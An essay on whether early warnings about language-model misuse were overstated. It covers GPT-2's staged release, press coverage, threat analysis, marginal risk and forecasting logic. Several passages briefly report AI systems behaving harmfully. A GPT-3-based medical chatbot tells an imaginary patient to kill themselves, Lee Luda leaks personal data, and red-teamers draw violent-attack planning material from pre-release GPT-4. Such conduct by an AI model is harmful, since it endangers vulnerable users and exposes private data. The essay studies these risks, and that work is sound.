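# Were the harms of early language models overstated?

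## The models and how they were released

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions. Researchers had built such programs for decades, but the public paid little attention until February 2019, when OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Developers and researchers warned at the time that language models would help people spread propaganda or commit fraud, and they later extended the warning to dangerous technical knowledge. Meanwhile, the models improved, and access widened from a few laboratories to anyone with a web browser. Judging the warnings requires knowing how well the models wrote and who could use them.

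### From continuing text to carrying out tasks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, express this as a product. The probability of a text $x$ made up of tokens $s_1$ to $s_n$ is the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, multiplied together:

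$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the internal numbers that determine these probabilities, until the model predicts its training text well. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for.

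Although this procedure doesn't specifically train the model to summarize or translate, a user can get it to do either by arranging the text so that the wanted answer is its likely continuation. For a summary, Radford and colleagues pasted in a news article and typed "TL;DR:" after it, the abbreviation people on the internet put before a short version. For a translation, they listed pairs of English and French sentences and left the last pair unfinished.

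GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, worked the same way at a much larger scale. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), it had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text, over a hundred times GPT-2's parameters and about fourteen times its text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model between 10 and 100 worked examples before each question, without changing its parameters. When they gave it only the first sentence of a news story, without examples, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and produced replies to it.

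A model of this kind is awkward to use for anyone who does not know the trick, so OpenAI next trained models further to respond to plain requests. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 adjusted to follow the user's intentions. *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT, built for conversation. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI took a model from the GPT-3.5 series and had people rank several alternative replies to the same message. It turned those rankings into an automatic score and adjusted the model towards replies that scored well. OpenAI followed the same pattern with GPT-4.

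These models are still programs that predict the next token, but the extra training means people need less skill to use them. A fraudster can now ask in ordinary words, though the developer can also train the model to refuse.

An agent is a model connected to tools that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. ChatGPT in 2022 could write software, but an agent can also run the software, read the error message, fix the fault and try again. Researchers compare agents by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human.

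### Who could use what

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers and offers access as a service can refuse customers or cut them off later. Restricting access in this way is one kind of safeguard, a term for anything that limits harmful use of a model. Other safeguards include trained refusals, filters and monitoring.

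| Date | Model | Who could use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 | Anyone, as a download: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, 1.5 billion in November | Delay between sizes; nothing on a copy after download |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Approved applicants; from late 2021, any developer in a supported country | Private weights, review of each application, usage limits, banned uses |
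| November 2022 | ChatGPT | The public, free of charge | Trained refusals, an automatic filter |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers, and developers from a waiting list | Trained refusals, filters, tests by outside experts before release |
| From 2025 | Agents | Mostly paying subscribers and developers | Typically monitoring, and a request for the user's consent before risky steps |
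| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Organisations that its developer selected | Restricted access |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 became the model case of staged release, which means publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, while watching for misuse. The plan took shape as it went along. In February OpenAI, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published only the smallest version and called the decision an experiment, adding that it was not sure the decision was right. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it put out the second size and shared the two largest with partners who worked on AI and security. (The early documents count the three smaller versions at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. They are the same models as in the table.)

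Delay was the only real safeguard in this scheme, and it did not keep the technology in expert hands for long. That spring, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, people could try the newly released versions on a website, Talk to Transformer, without installing anything. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the makers of a similar model named GROVER also chose not to publish their large versions. But by November others had released language models bigger than GPT-2, and OpenAI published the last version, partly, it said, to give the field one complete example of a staged release. It also cited a Cornell University survey in which readers scored the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The largest version got 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so the final release added little to what was already available.

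Unlike GPT-2, GPT-3 was not available for download. Customers' software sent text to OpenAI's computers and received a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for the change: the service would bring in money for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could withdraw access if it needed to. Only the last reason concerns safety, though it addresses the main weakness of the GPT-2 plan. OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it. The company said it would cut off access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grass-roots support).

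OpenAI (2020) reported that by September it had received tens of thousands of applications and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. OpenAI then gradually loosened its restrictions. When the service opened to developers generally, IT Pro reported in *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* that the content rules still barred political, violent and hateful material, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI would keep reviewing every project. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had relied on long misleading articles, but it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules.

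ChatGPT then removed most of the remaining barriers to use. It was free and needed no programming, and more than a million people tried it within days. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, it was no more powerful in any important way than earlier versions of GPT-3 and was prone to the same mistakes. If that is right, the main change in November 2022 was in access and ease of use. Safeguards now had to work with users nobody had vetted. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse improper requests and used a filter to warn about or block some unsafe content, but it acknowledged that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions and that the filter would miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

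GPT-4 came with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. From late 2023 the leading developers also published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they said they would add safeguards. Access has not widened steadily since then. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it chose, for reasons that remain in dispute. Most people had also been unable to use GPT-2 when it was announced seven years earlier, though Claude Mythos Preview belonged to the generation of agents.

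### What GPT-2 could write

The best-known sample of GPT-2's writing starts with two sentences written by a person, about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story for most of a page in the style of a news report. In the continuation, an evolutionary biologist named Dr. Jorge Pérez, of the University of La Paz, goes up a mountain with companions. He is quoted several times, and his name stays the same to the end. This was startling for a program that only predicts the next token. The continuation also contradicts itself, naming the unicorns after "their distinctive horn" and then saying in the next sentence that they have four horns.

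Radford and colleagues disclosed that they picked this sample from ten. This matters considerably for the question of misuse, because a person still had to choose the output. OpenAI estimated that about half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. Results on technical subjects could be poor. The model repeated itself, changed topic without warning and sometimes wrote of fires burning under water.

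GPT-2 was close to useless as a source of information. When Radford and colleagues tested it on a standard set of factual questions, it answered 4.1% correctly, while systems of the time that looked up documents managed 30 to 50%. Even among the 1% of answers it rated most probable, more than a third were wrong. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, but wrongly named California as the largest American state by area. Its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences taken at random from the article. The researchers called its performance on such tasks, without further training, "far from use-able".

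### What GPT-3 could write

GPT-3 was particularly good at writing short news articles. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site Newser and had the model write an article of about 200 words for each, after showing it three real articles as examples. About 80 Americans then tried to distinguish its articles from those written by journalists. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the articles came from a deliberately bad model, they were right 86% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention. Accuracy was also 52% for articles of about 500 words. The article that people found hardest to identify reported a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage, and only 12% of the judgements on it were correct.

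This was better evidence than the unicorn example, because software selected the outputs and nobody removed the failures. However, GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, so it made up details to fill out the article, and a reader who checked them could have caught it. The experiment also tested only whether participants could judge who had written a text. It did not measure whether they believed the text, or whether it would have changed their minds or led them to send anyone money.

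The model had clear weaknesses outside short articles. Brown and colleagues found that it had trouble with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" It added two-digit numbers without a mistake, but got about 80% of three-digit sums right and only about 10% of five-digit sums. Longer texts repeated themselves, lost coherence and sometimes contradicted themselves. The researchers noted that if an automated propaganda account wrote sense 99% of the time and nonsense 1% of the time, somebody would still have to read everything before it went out, which limits how far the operation can grow.

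Ordinary chat models in late 2026 easily handle the cheese question and the sums, so GPT-3's failures on them are evidence about the warnings of 2019 and 2020 but little evidence about later ones.

Even in 2020, the quality of a model's writing was not enough to show how dangerous the model was. That also depended on the baseline, meaning what a person could do without the model, using search engines, books and other people. A model's uplift is how much it improves a person's chance of success over that baseline. A fluent article offers little uplift to a propagandist who already employs cheap writers. Correct instructions for a laboratory procedure may offer little to a novice who lacks tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions convey poorly.

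Realised harm is damage that has occurred and that investigators can trace to the use of a model. A warning of a harm that did not occur is a false alarm, even if the warning was reasonable at the time. The question is whether the warnings about these models overstated what the models could do.

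## What the warnings of 2019 to 2023 said

The people who built and studied early language models wrote more cautiously about the dangers than the headlines most people remember, which were usually some version of "too dangerous to release". Their worries also changed between 2019 and 2023.

Four documents show how the warnings changed. OpenAI published a post with GPT-2 in February 2019, and the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, from May 2020, included a section on misuse. In 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, listed 21 risks in six groups in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* followed in March 2023. For each warning, the table lists the model, the harm, who would cause it, how likely the authors thought it was and when they expected it.

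| Warning | Model | Harm | Actor | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | GPT-2 and models like it | Misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing | "Malicious actors", some of them political | OpenAI could "imagine" it | No date; concerns "may grow over time" |
| Brown and colleagues, May 2020 | GPT-3 and its successors | Misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and government processes, fraudulent essays, pretexting | Criminals of low or middling skill; well-funded groups, some with state backing | Not an immediate threat from the less skilled; no visible change among the well-funded | "Eventually" |
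| Weidinger and colleagues, December 2021 | Large language models in general | Disinformation, fraud and manipulation, malicious code, surveillance and censorship | "Malicious users", from scammers to censors | "Anticipated", as opposed to "observed" | No date, but nothing that needed abilities several years away |
| OpenAI, March 2023 | GPT-4 | Illicit advice and help with weapons, alongside disinformation and other older fears | People or groups seeking weapons, among others | Testers obtained harmful replies; further help to such groups was something that "may" happen | Already, in the version that testers used before release |

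Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software, and pretexting means inventing a story to win a victim's trust.

The columns on likelihood and timing contain very little because none of the warnings gave a probability or a year for misuse. Anyone checking the warnings against events therefore has to decide how long to wait. The columns on harm are much more specific and are the easiest to compare with what happened later.

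### Dangerous now, open to misuse, or dangerous later

Accounts of this period tend to merge three claims that require different evidence: that a particular model is dangerous now, that somebody could misuse it, and that its successors will be dangerous. One convincing fake product review is enough to show that somebody could misuse a model. Showing that a model is dangerous now requires evidence that it makes some harm more common or more serious than it would otherwise be. The claim about successors is a forecast that depends on how the technology improves.

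In February 2019 OpenAI mostly argued that somebody could misuse GPT-2. It listed four malicious applications it could imagine, alongside four useful ones (writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition). Its evidence was modest but suited to the claim. After further training on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write a review with a chosen star rating and product category. A dishonest seller could use this to produce fake reviews. But OpenAI's post included no test of whether shoppers would believe the reviews, and no comparison with the cost of paying people to write them.

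The post also predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much of its research OpenAI published. It described GPT-2 as possibly an early case of such concerns, which "may grow over time". By August, OpenAI had dropped the "may" and wrote that the issues with large models "are going to grow, rather than diminish, over time". It had become more confident about where the technology was going while releasing larger and larger versions of the same model. This is consistent if OpenAI was mainly worried about GPT-2's successors, but it would be odd if OpenAI had thought GPT-2 itself was a serious threat.

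Brown and colleagues were fairly reassuring about GPT-3 itself but warned about the models that would follow it. They called GPT-3's ability to write several paragraphs that people struggle to tell from human writing "a concerning milestone", because many kinds of fraud and propaganda depend on people who can write well enough, and a model that writes well removes that obstacle. But they judged that less skilled criminals did not pose an immediate threat with these models. They forecast that researchers would "eventually" build models consistent and controllable enough to interest malicious people more. They also explained that they had concentrated on harms to encourage research into them, not because they thought the harms were necessarily greater than the benefits.

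Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". For anticipated risks, researchers still needed to establish how likely they were and in what circumstances they would matter. The table labelled all four malicious uses "anticipated".

The risks labelled "observed" were mostly faults in the models' ordinary behaviour. In one set of tests, GPT-3 associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. A South Korean chatbot named Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. When doctors tested a medical chatbot based on GPT-3, it told an imaginary patient that they should kill themselves. The firmest claims of present harm in these years therefore concerned bias, privacy and bad advice, which could cause harm without any criminal use of the models. Evidence that the fears about propagandists were exaggerated does not bear on these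 claims.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-4 were the closest a developer came to calling its own model dangerous. In the month it released the model, OpenAI listed "increased adeptness at providing illicit advice" among its safety challenges, along with dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with both harmless and harmful uses. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI* (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that experts selected by OpenAI drew harmful replies out of the model, including material useful for planning violent attacks. They were testing a pre-release version, and OpenAI described the changes it had made to prepare GPT-4 for the public. Its position was therefore that the model had some dangerous abilities but could still be released with safeguards. This differed from its position on GPT-2, when it withheld the full model without having established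 that it was dangerous.

### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI did not use this phrase in its February 2019 post. It wrote that it was withholding the full model because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

The next day, the phrase appeared in the British newspaper The Independent, in Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. Cockburn attributed it to OpenAI in the headline and, slightly reworded, in his opening sentence, but nothing he quoted from OpenAI contains it. In the nearest passage, OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale". Cockburn's paraphrase turned this concern about how people might use a kind of technology into a judgment about one program.

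He may not have been the first to do so. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* describes many reports on 14 February about an AI so dangerous that OpenAI could not release it. By 17 February the technology site TechCrunch had its own version, under a headline that does not identify who considered the model dangerous. Bailey passed that headline on to readers of his website in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It’s Considered too Dangerous*. Some outlets kept closer to the original, including TechCentral.ie, whose *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of ‘malicious applications’* (2019) took its key words from OpenAI's statement.

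The timing probably helped the stronger version spread. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* points to heightened awareness of deepfakes, synthetic images and videos of people doing or saying things they never did, in the months before the announcement. Cockburn noted that GPT-2 had been nicknamed "deepfakes for text". The claim later spread to GPT-3. In late 2021, IT Pro's headline on the model's general opening called it a tool "previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public", although customers had been using it since 2020 and Brown and colleagues had never described it that way.

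OpenAI's wording differs from the headline mainly in being less certain. "Too dangerous to release" implies that somebody had assessed the danger and found it too great. OpenAI presented its decision as an experiment that might be a mistake, and planned to discuss it publicly again after six months. It also acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce GPT-2 and publish it. It hoped only to limit the number of organisations able to publish such a model at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It compared the situation to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long argued about when to publish work that others could misuse. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later said it had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous, only that it wasn't completely sure the model was safe. Its representatives added that they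 were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2 specifically.

This defence is only partly convincing, because OpenAI was judging specific models as well as text generators in general. It withheld a particular model, and people reasonably take that as a judgement about the model. In May 2019 it also ranked the versions of GPT-2 by risk. It considered the 345-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one but "substantially lower" in risk than the full version. To decide whether to release the 345-million-parameter version, OpenAI looked at how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others were likely to build something similar and whether anyone was already misusing the models. It remained uncertain about several of these judgements.

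The Next Web also put some of the blame on OpenAI's email to journalists, half of which was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of publishing AI models. The press overstated OpenAI's claim, but the email made this easy, because a reporter with a deadline could join the two halves and conclude that OpenAI thought GPT-2 was dangerous. Howard (2019) reported within a day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, that many academics who work on language were hostile and that some of them suspected a bid for publicity.

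### Who would do it, and how soon

In its 2019 post, OpenAI said little about who would misuse GPT-2. It mentioned malicious actors who were already using automated tools, fake accounts and teams of trolls to harass people online, and suggested that research on synthetic text, images and sound might combine to give these actors new abilities. It did not say which of them would want a language model or why.

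Brown and colleagues made a more serious attempt, using a method from computer security in which analysts identify possible threats and judge the risk of each by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They then looked at two kinds of actor.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, reports that OpenAI monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, harmful software and computer fraud, to learn how criminals of low or middling skill viewed language models. OpenAI found a good deal of discussion about misusing the models after GPT-2 appeared in spring 2019, but fewer experiments and no successful use since then. The discussions also tended to coincide with media coverage of language models. That coverage may have drawn criminals' attention to the technology, though the correlation cannot establish this.

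Well-funded groups, some of which work for governments, do not usually discuss their operations openly, so Brown and colleagues consulted professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had seen no discernible difference since GPT-2 in the kinds of operation that might benefit from a language model. They thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling their output were at an early stage.

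This evidence is useful because somebody looked for misuse instead of only imagining it. But a group that used GPT-2 competently and in secret might have left no trace that an analyst would recognise, and the people who reported the lack of misuse had mostly built the model themselves. Still, they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger and then report that hardly anyone was misusing the model.

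Weidinger and colleagues also questioned whether language models would be worth the cost to criminals. They noted a prediction that hiring people to write disinformation would remain cheaper, and thought it unclear whether propagandists had any incentive to switch from simpler methods. They argued that a language model would save scammers little on sending emails, since sending a million already costs almost nothing. The greater expense comes when a victim replies and a human scammer usually has to take over. A model that could keep up the conversation for a few rounds could identify the most gullible people automatically, so scammers would spend their time only on them. It could also imitate a relative or colleague after further training on that person's messages.

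They suggested that the biggest danger from disinformation might be the false appearance of a majority. Their main example was a 2017 American public consultation on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), which automated submissions had overwhelmed. This happened two years before GPT-2, so it shows that some people want to fake public opinion and that they could do it without a modern language model. Any uplift from language models has to be measured against what was already possible.

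The most useful statements about timing are indirect. Weidinger and colleagues, who finished their work in summer 2021, left out any risk that depended on abilities several years away or on several large steps beyond the models they had. They must therefore have considered the harms on their list possible fairly soon, and none of these documents comes closer to setting a deadline. Brown and colleagues gave a condition instead of a date. They thought less skilled criminals posed no immediate threat, but said "significant improvements in reliability" could change that view. If later models became much more reliable and criminals still ignored them, that would count against the warning, whereas a warning that harm will come "eventually" can't be disproved by waiting.

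### From persuasive text to technical knowledge

Every harm that OpenAI listed in 2019 came from people reading deceptive, abusive or unwanted text. Brown and colleagues warned more broadly of any socially harmful activity "that relies on generating text", but their examples were of the same type. Some people now recall that developers in the GPT-3 era feared their models would teach people to make weapons, but these documents do not support that.

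These lists were not meant to be exhaustive, and OpenAI explicitly left room for applications it could not yet anticipate. The absence of weapons therefore doesn't prove that its researchers had never thought of them. But they had little reason to worry about weapons, because GPT-2 was too unreliable on facts to teach anyone much chemistry.

Weidinger and colleagues warned that people might use language models to develop code for "viruses or weapon systems". They meant computer viruses and autonomous weapons, which need software. Their example for viruses was a request for a program to break into the computers of the Panama Canal Authority. Coding tools still needed a good deal of human supervision in 2021, but Weidinger and colleagues feared that these tools might improve until they could write harmful programs largely on their own. The makers of one such tool, based on GPT-3, had already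 suggested that it could lower the cost of developing malware that keeps changing its form to avoid detection.

The same researchers also described information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information that causes harm or helps someone to cause it. Instructions for a biological or chemical weapon would have fitted this category. The researchers' examples included a person's private details, a security flaw at NASA and which members of parliament might accept a bribe. They also worried about unfixed software flaws, which programmers had discussed on web pages that ended up in GPT-2's training data. None of these examples involved making a weapon. By the end of 2021, researchers recognized that a model might reveal dangerous true information, but they were applying that idea to secrets and software.

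OpenAI's GPT-4 system card is the first of these four documents to warn about weapons knowledge. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described its three-page section on "Proliferation of Conventional and Unconventional Weapons". OpenAI had tested whether its models could give the necessary information to people trying to develop, acquire or spread nuclear, radiological and other unconventional weapons. In its notes to the card, OpenAI added that GPT-4 could contribute to conventional weapons such as small arms, and that malicious people "may" benefit from combining it with web browsing and open-source tools. The GPT-2 post and the GPT-3 paper don't contain this warning, though someone may well have raised the idea earlier in a less prominent place.

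In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI (2023) still included the older fears about bias, disinformation and privacy among the risks it foresaw. But developers were now issuing two quite different kinds of warning under the same name.

A model needed only fluency to cause the harms feared in 2019, such as fake news and spam. A false news story works if people believe it, so a model that makes up details can still be useful to a propagandist. To cause the weapons harms feared in 2023, a model had to be right about difficult technical matters and help people do more than they could without it. False instructions for a weapon fail, and they may injure the person who follows them. Spam does a little harm to each of a great many people, whereas one successful attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands. Under the method that Brown and colleagues borrowed from computer security, a harm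 that large can be a serious risk even when it is unlikely. The record on fake news and spam is therefore weak evidence of whether the warnings about weapons were overstated.

Some later warnings were also easier to check because they gave a timeframe. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, who had co-written the GPT-2 post and by then led Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would supply the missing steps for a biological attack.

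## What would make a warning overstated

Someone who calls a warning overstated may mean that the model could not do what was feared, that it could but made little difference, that the harm was further off than predicted, or that the warning was stated with too much certainty. A warning can contain one of these errors without the others.

### Four errors

A warning overstates *ability* if the model cannot do what the warner describes. For example, a warning in 2019 that GPT-2 would teach amateurs to make explosives would have been wrong, whatever the amateurs wanted, because GPT-2 answered about 4% of ordinary factual questions correctly. These errors are the easiest to find because anyone with access to the model can test it. The tester still has to decide how many attempts to allow. The best of ten answers makes the model look more capable than it usually is, but a patient criminal could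 also generate ten answers and pick the best.

A warning overstates *uplift* if the model can do a harmful task but people could do it almost as well without the model. GPT-2 could write fake Amazon reviews, but if a dishonest seller can already buy them for very little, a warning that GPT-2 will flood Amazon with them overstates the difference the model makes. Testing the model alone can't reveal this error, so researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, as they later did in trials on biological knowledge.

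A warning overstates *speed* if the harm comes later than the warner said. Somebody who predicted in 2019 that machine-written propaganda would swamp the 2020 American election would have been right about the technology but wrong about the date if it swamped a later election instead. Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 post, later drew a lesson about timing from it. When a warning comes too early, people take precautions they do not need yet and may have lost patience by the time they do. Amodei's "two to three years" ran out in July 2026, so anyone can now check his forecast.

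A warning overstates *confidence* if the warner treats the harm as more probable than the evidence allows. If GPT-2 was safe to publish, The Independent's headline was wrong, but OpenAI's more tentative post was not. A single outcome seldom reveals overconfidence unless the warner was nearly certain. Overconfidence is easier to detect across many forecasts, because about one in five of the harms that someone rates at 20% should happen. The warnings of 2019 to 2023 gave no probabilities, so nobody can score them this way.

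A warning can be free of these errors even if the harm never happens. If someone correctly puts the chance of a harm at 5%, there is still a 95% chance that it won't happen.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out a procedure for judging uplift. Their subject was open-weight models, and some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish them, including Meta and Hugging Face. They defined *marginal risk* as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that an open-weight model creates, beyond the risk from closed models or older technologies such as web search. An analyst estimates it in six steps. For phishing emails, these would be:

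1. Name the threat, including who would send the emails and with what resources.
2. Establish how much phishing people already suffer without open models.
3. Establish what already protects them, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, for example by getting more emails past the filters.
5. Work out how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using language models themselves.
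6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. A study of disinformation estimated how much a model would save a propagandist on writing, but not what the propagandist spends on maintaining fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which is probably the larger cost. A study of biological weapons did not compare the models' information with what was already on the internet. An incomplete study's conclusion may still be correct, but the study cannot establish on its own that open models have made society less safe.

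Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves and got very different answers. They rated the marginal risk as low for finding flaws in software, because they knew of no attacker who had successfully automated this work with an open model. Attackers have long had other automatic tools for it, and defenders can use the same tools. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People had made such images for years with Photoshop and face-swapping programs, but once somebody has adjusted an open image model to depict a particular person, people with no skill can make them, and there were already victims.

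The finding on software flaws describes early 2024. It also depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that open releases should be judged by their marginal risk. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the alternatives.

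Whether a warning looks overstated depends heavily on which alternatives the analyst compares the model with. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared one of its open-weight models with open and closed models that people could already use. That comparison is sensible for one release. But if every developer compares its model with the last one another developer published, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total increase becomes large. Judging whether language models as a whole have made fraud easier requires a baseline with no language models.

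Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it leaves out the benefits. It also covers only the dangers people have thought of.

### When a precaution pays

A warning may contain none of the four errors and still describe something that probably won't happen. Whether anyone should act on it depends on what acting costs. On average, a precaution pays if

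$$p \times L \times e > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm, $L$ is the loss if it happens, $e$ is the share of that loss the precaution would avert, and $C$ is what the precaution costs. Take a cost of 1, a loss of 100 and a precaution that averts half of it. The precaution saves $50p$ on average, so it pays whenever $p$ is above 2%. At 3% it is worth taking, although 97 times in 100 it will turn out to have been unnecessary.

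Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied a simpler version of this rule, familiar in weather forecasting, to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each give up an hour's work at $10 an hour, they lose $60. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore call out whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as 90% of his calls could then be false. This assumes the villagers save every sheep when they come. If they save only half, the threshold doubles to 20%.

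A more realistic case is the eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan, which killed 63 people in 2014. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) estimated that closing the mountain whenever a forecasting program put the risk above a set level would have led to 40 false alarms but reduced losses by about 90%. Closing footpaths is cheap, so many mistaken closures cost less than one eruption with hikers near the summit. The estimate rests on a single eruption and assumes that people would have obeyed every closure.

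Nobody has figures like these for language models, so the formula is more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding who is right. Two people may agree that GPT-2 was unlikely to do much harm and still disagree about staged release, because one of them considers delaying research more harmful. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* draws the same distinction for medicine, where updating an alert to doctors is acceptable even with many false alarms, but moving staff and equipment on a large scale requires more confidence. Holding back the full GPT-2 for nine months was closer to updating an alert, while a law against publishing model weights would need much stronger grounds.

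The formula is also easy to abuse when the feared loss is enormous. If the loss in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.02%, and hardly anyone can tell a probability of 0.02% from one of 0.002%. Someone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough loss, unless somebody also checks whether the precaution would work and what else it would damage.

### How little a clean record proves

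People who think the warnings were overstated often point out that the disasters did not happen. For unlikely harms this is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that twenty independent warnings each concern a harm with a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none of the harms happens is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If twenty warnings each describe a harm that has a 5% chance of occurring, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of the harms occurs. If the true chance is only 0.5% each, that figure rises to $0.995^{20}$, or about 90%. Seeing no harm is therefore about 2.5 times as likely on the lower estimate as on the higher one. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally plausible should now be about 72% confident in the lower one. That is a meaningful change, but it is far from a refutation of the higher estimate. It would take about 65 warnings without a single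 harm for the evidence to favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

Actual warnings are also seldom independent. Many of those about language models relied on the same belief, that propagandists and fraudsters are limited by a lack of fluent text. In the extreme case, where either all twenty warnings come true or none does, the chance that none does is 95% on the higher estimate and 99.5% on the lower, so seeing none come true barely favours either estimate.

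A clean record counts for much more against a confident warner. If each of the twenty warnings had been of a 50% chance of harm, the probability of seeing none would be about one in a million. A clean record also counts for more when the harm would be frequent if the warner were right. A flood of machine-written spam should show up every day, so a quiet year is strong evidence against it. With a rare disaster, nearly everyone, including those who are worried, expects most years to be quiet. This problem came up in Ardid and colleagues' study of Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields on its slopes. Late in the study period, precautions had cost more than doing nothing would have, but they attributed this to lucky timing and few people being in the way, not to the mountain being safe.

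### Crying wolf

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about AI's future, argues that a good lookout will raise some false alarms. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than running up the hill for nothing, up to 99 wasted runs are worth it to stop one wolf, so a lookout who is never wrong is waiting too long. Grace points out that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people are now accused of crying wolf when they were honestly worried about something that turned out fine. When people asked her whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf over some earlier GPT model, her instinct was to say she knew of no such case. She came to think this reply was a mistake, because it concedes that a single unfulfilled warning would be shameful, and people who believe that will keep quiet until they are certain. She also doesn't want to excuse an alarmist forever, so she proposes keeping detailed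 records of people's predictions and scoring them.

Some evidence supports the fear of embarrassment she describes. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expected to be blamed if nothing happened. In one study, 500 AI researchers were asked to imagine warning about risks from AI. They worried more about being criticized for raising an unlikely, severe risk than for raising a likely, moderate one. The situations were imagined, but the results suggest that people may warn too little about unlikely disasters as well as too much.

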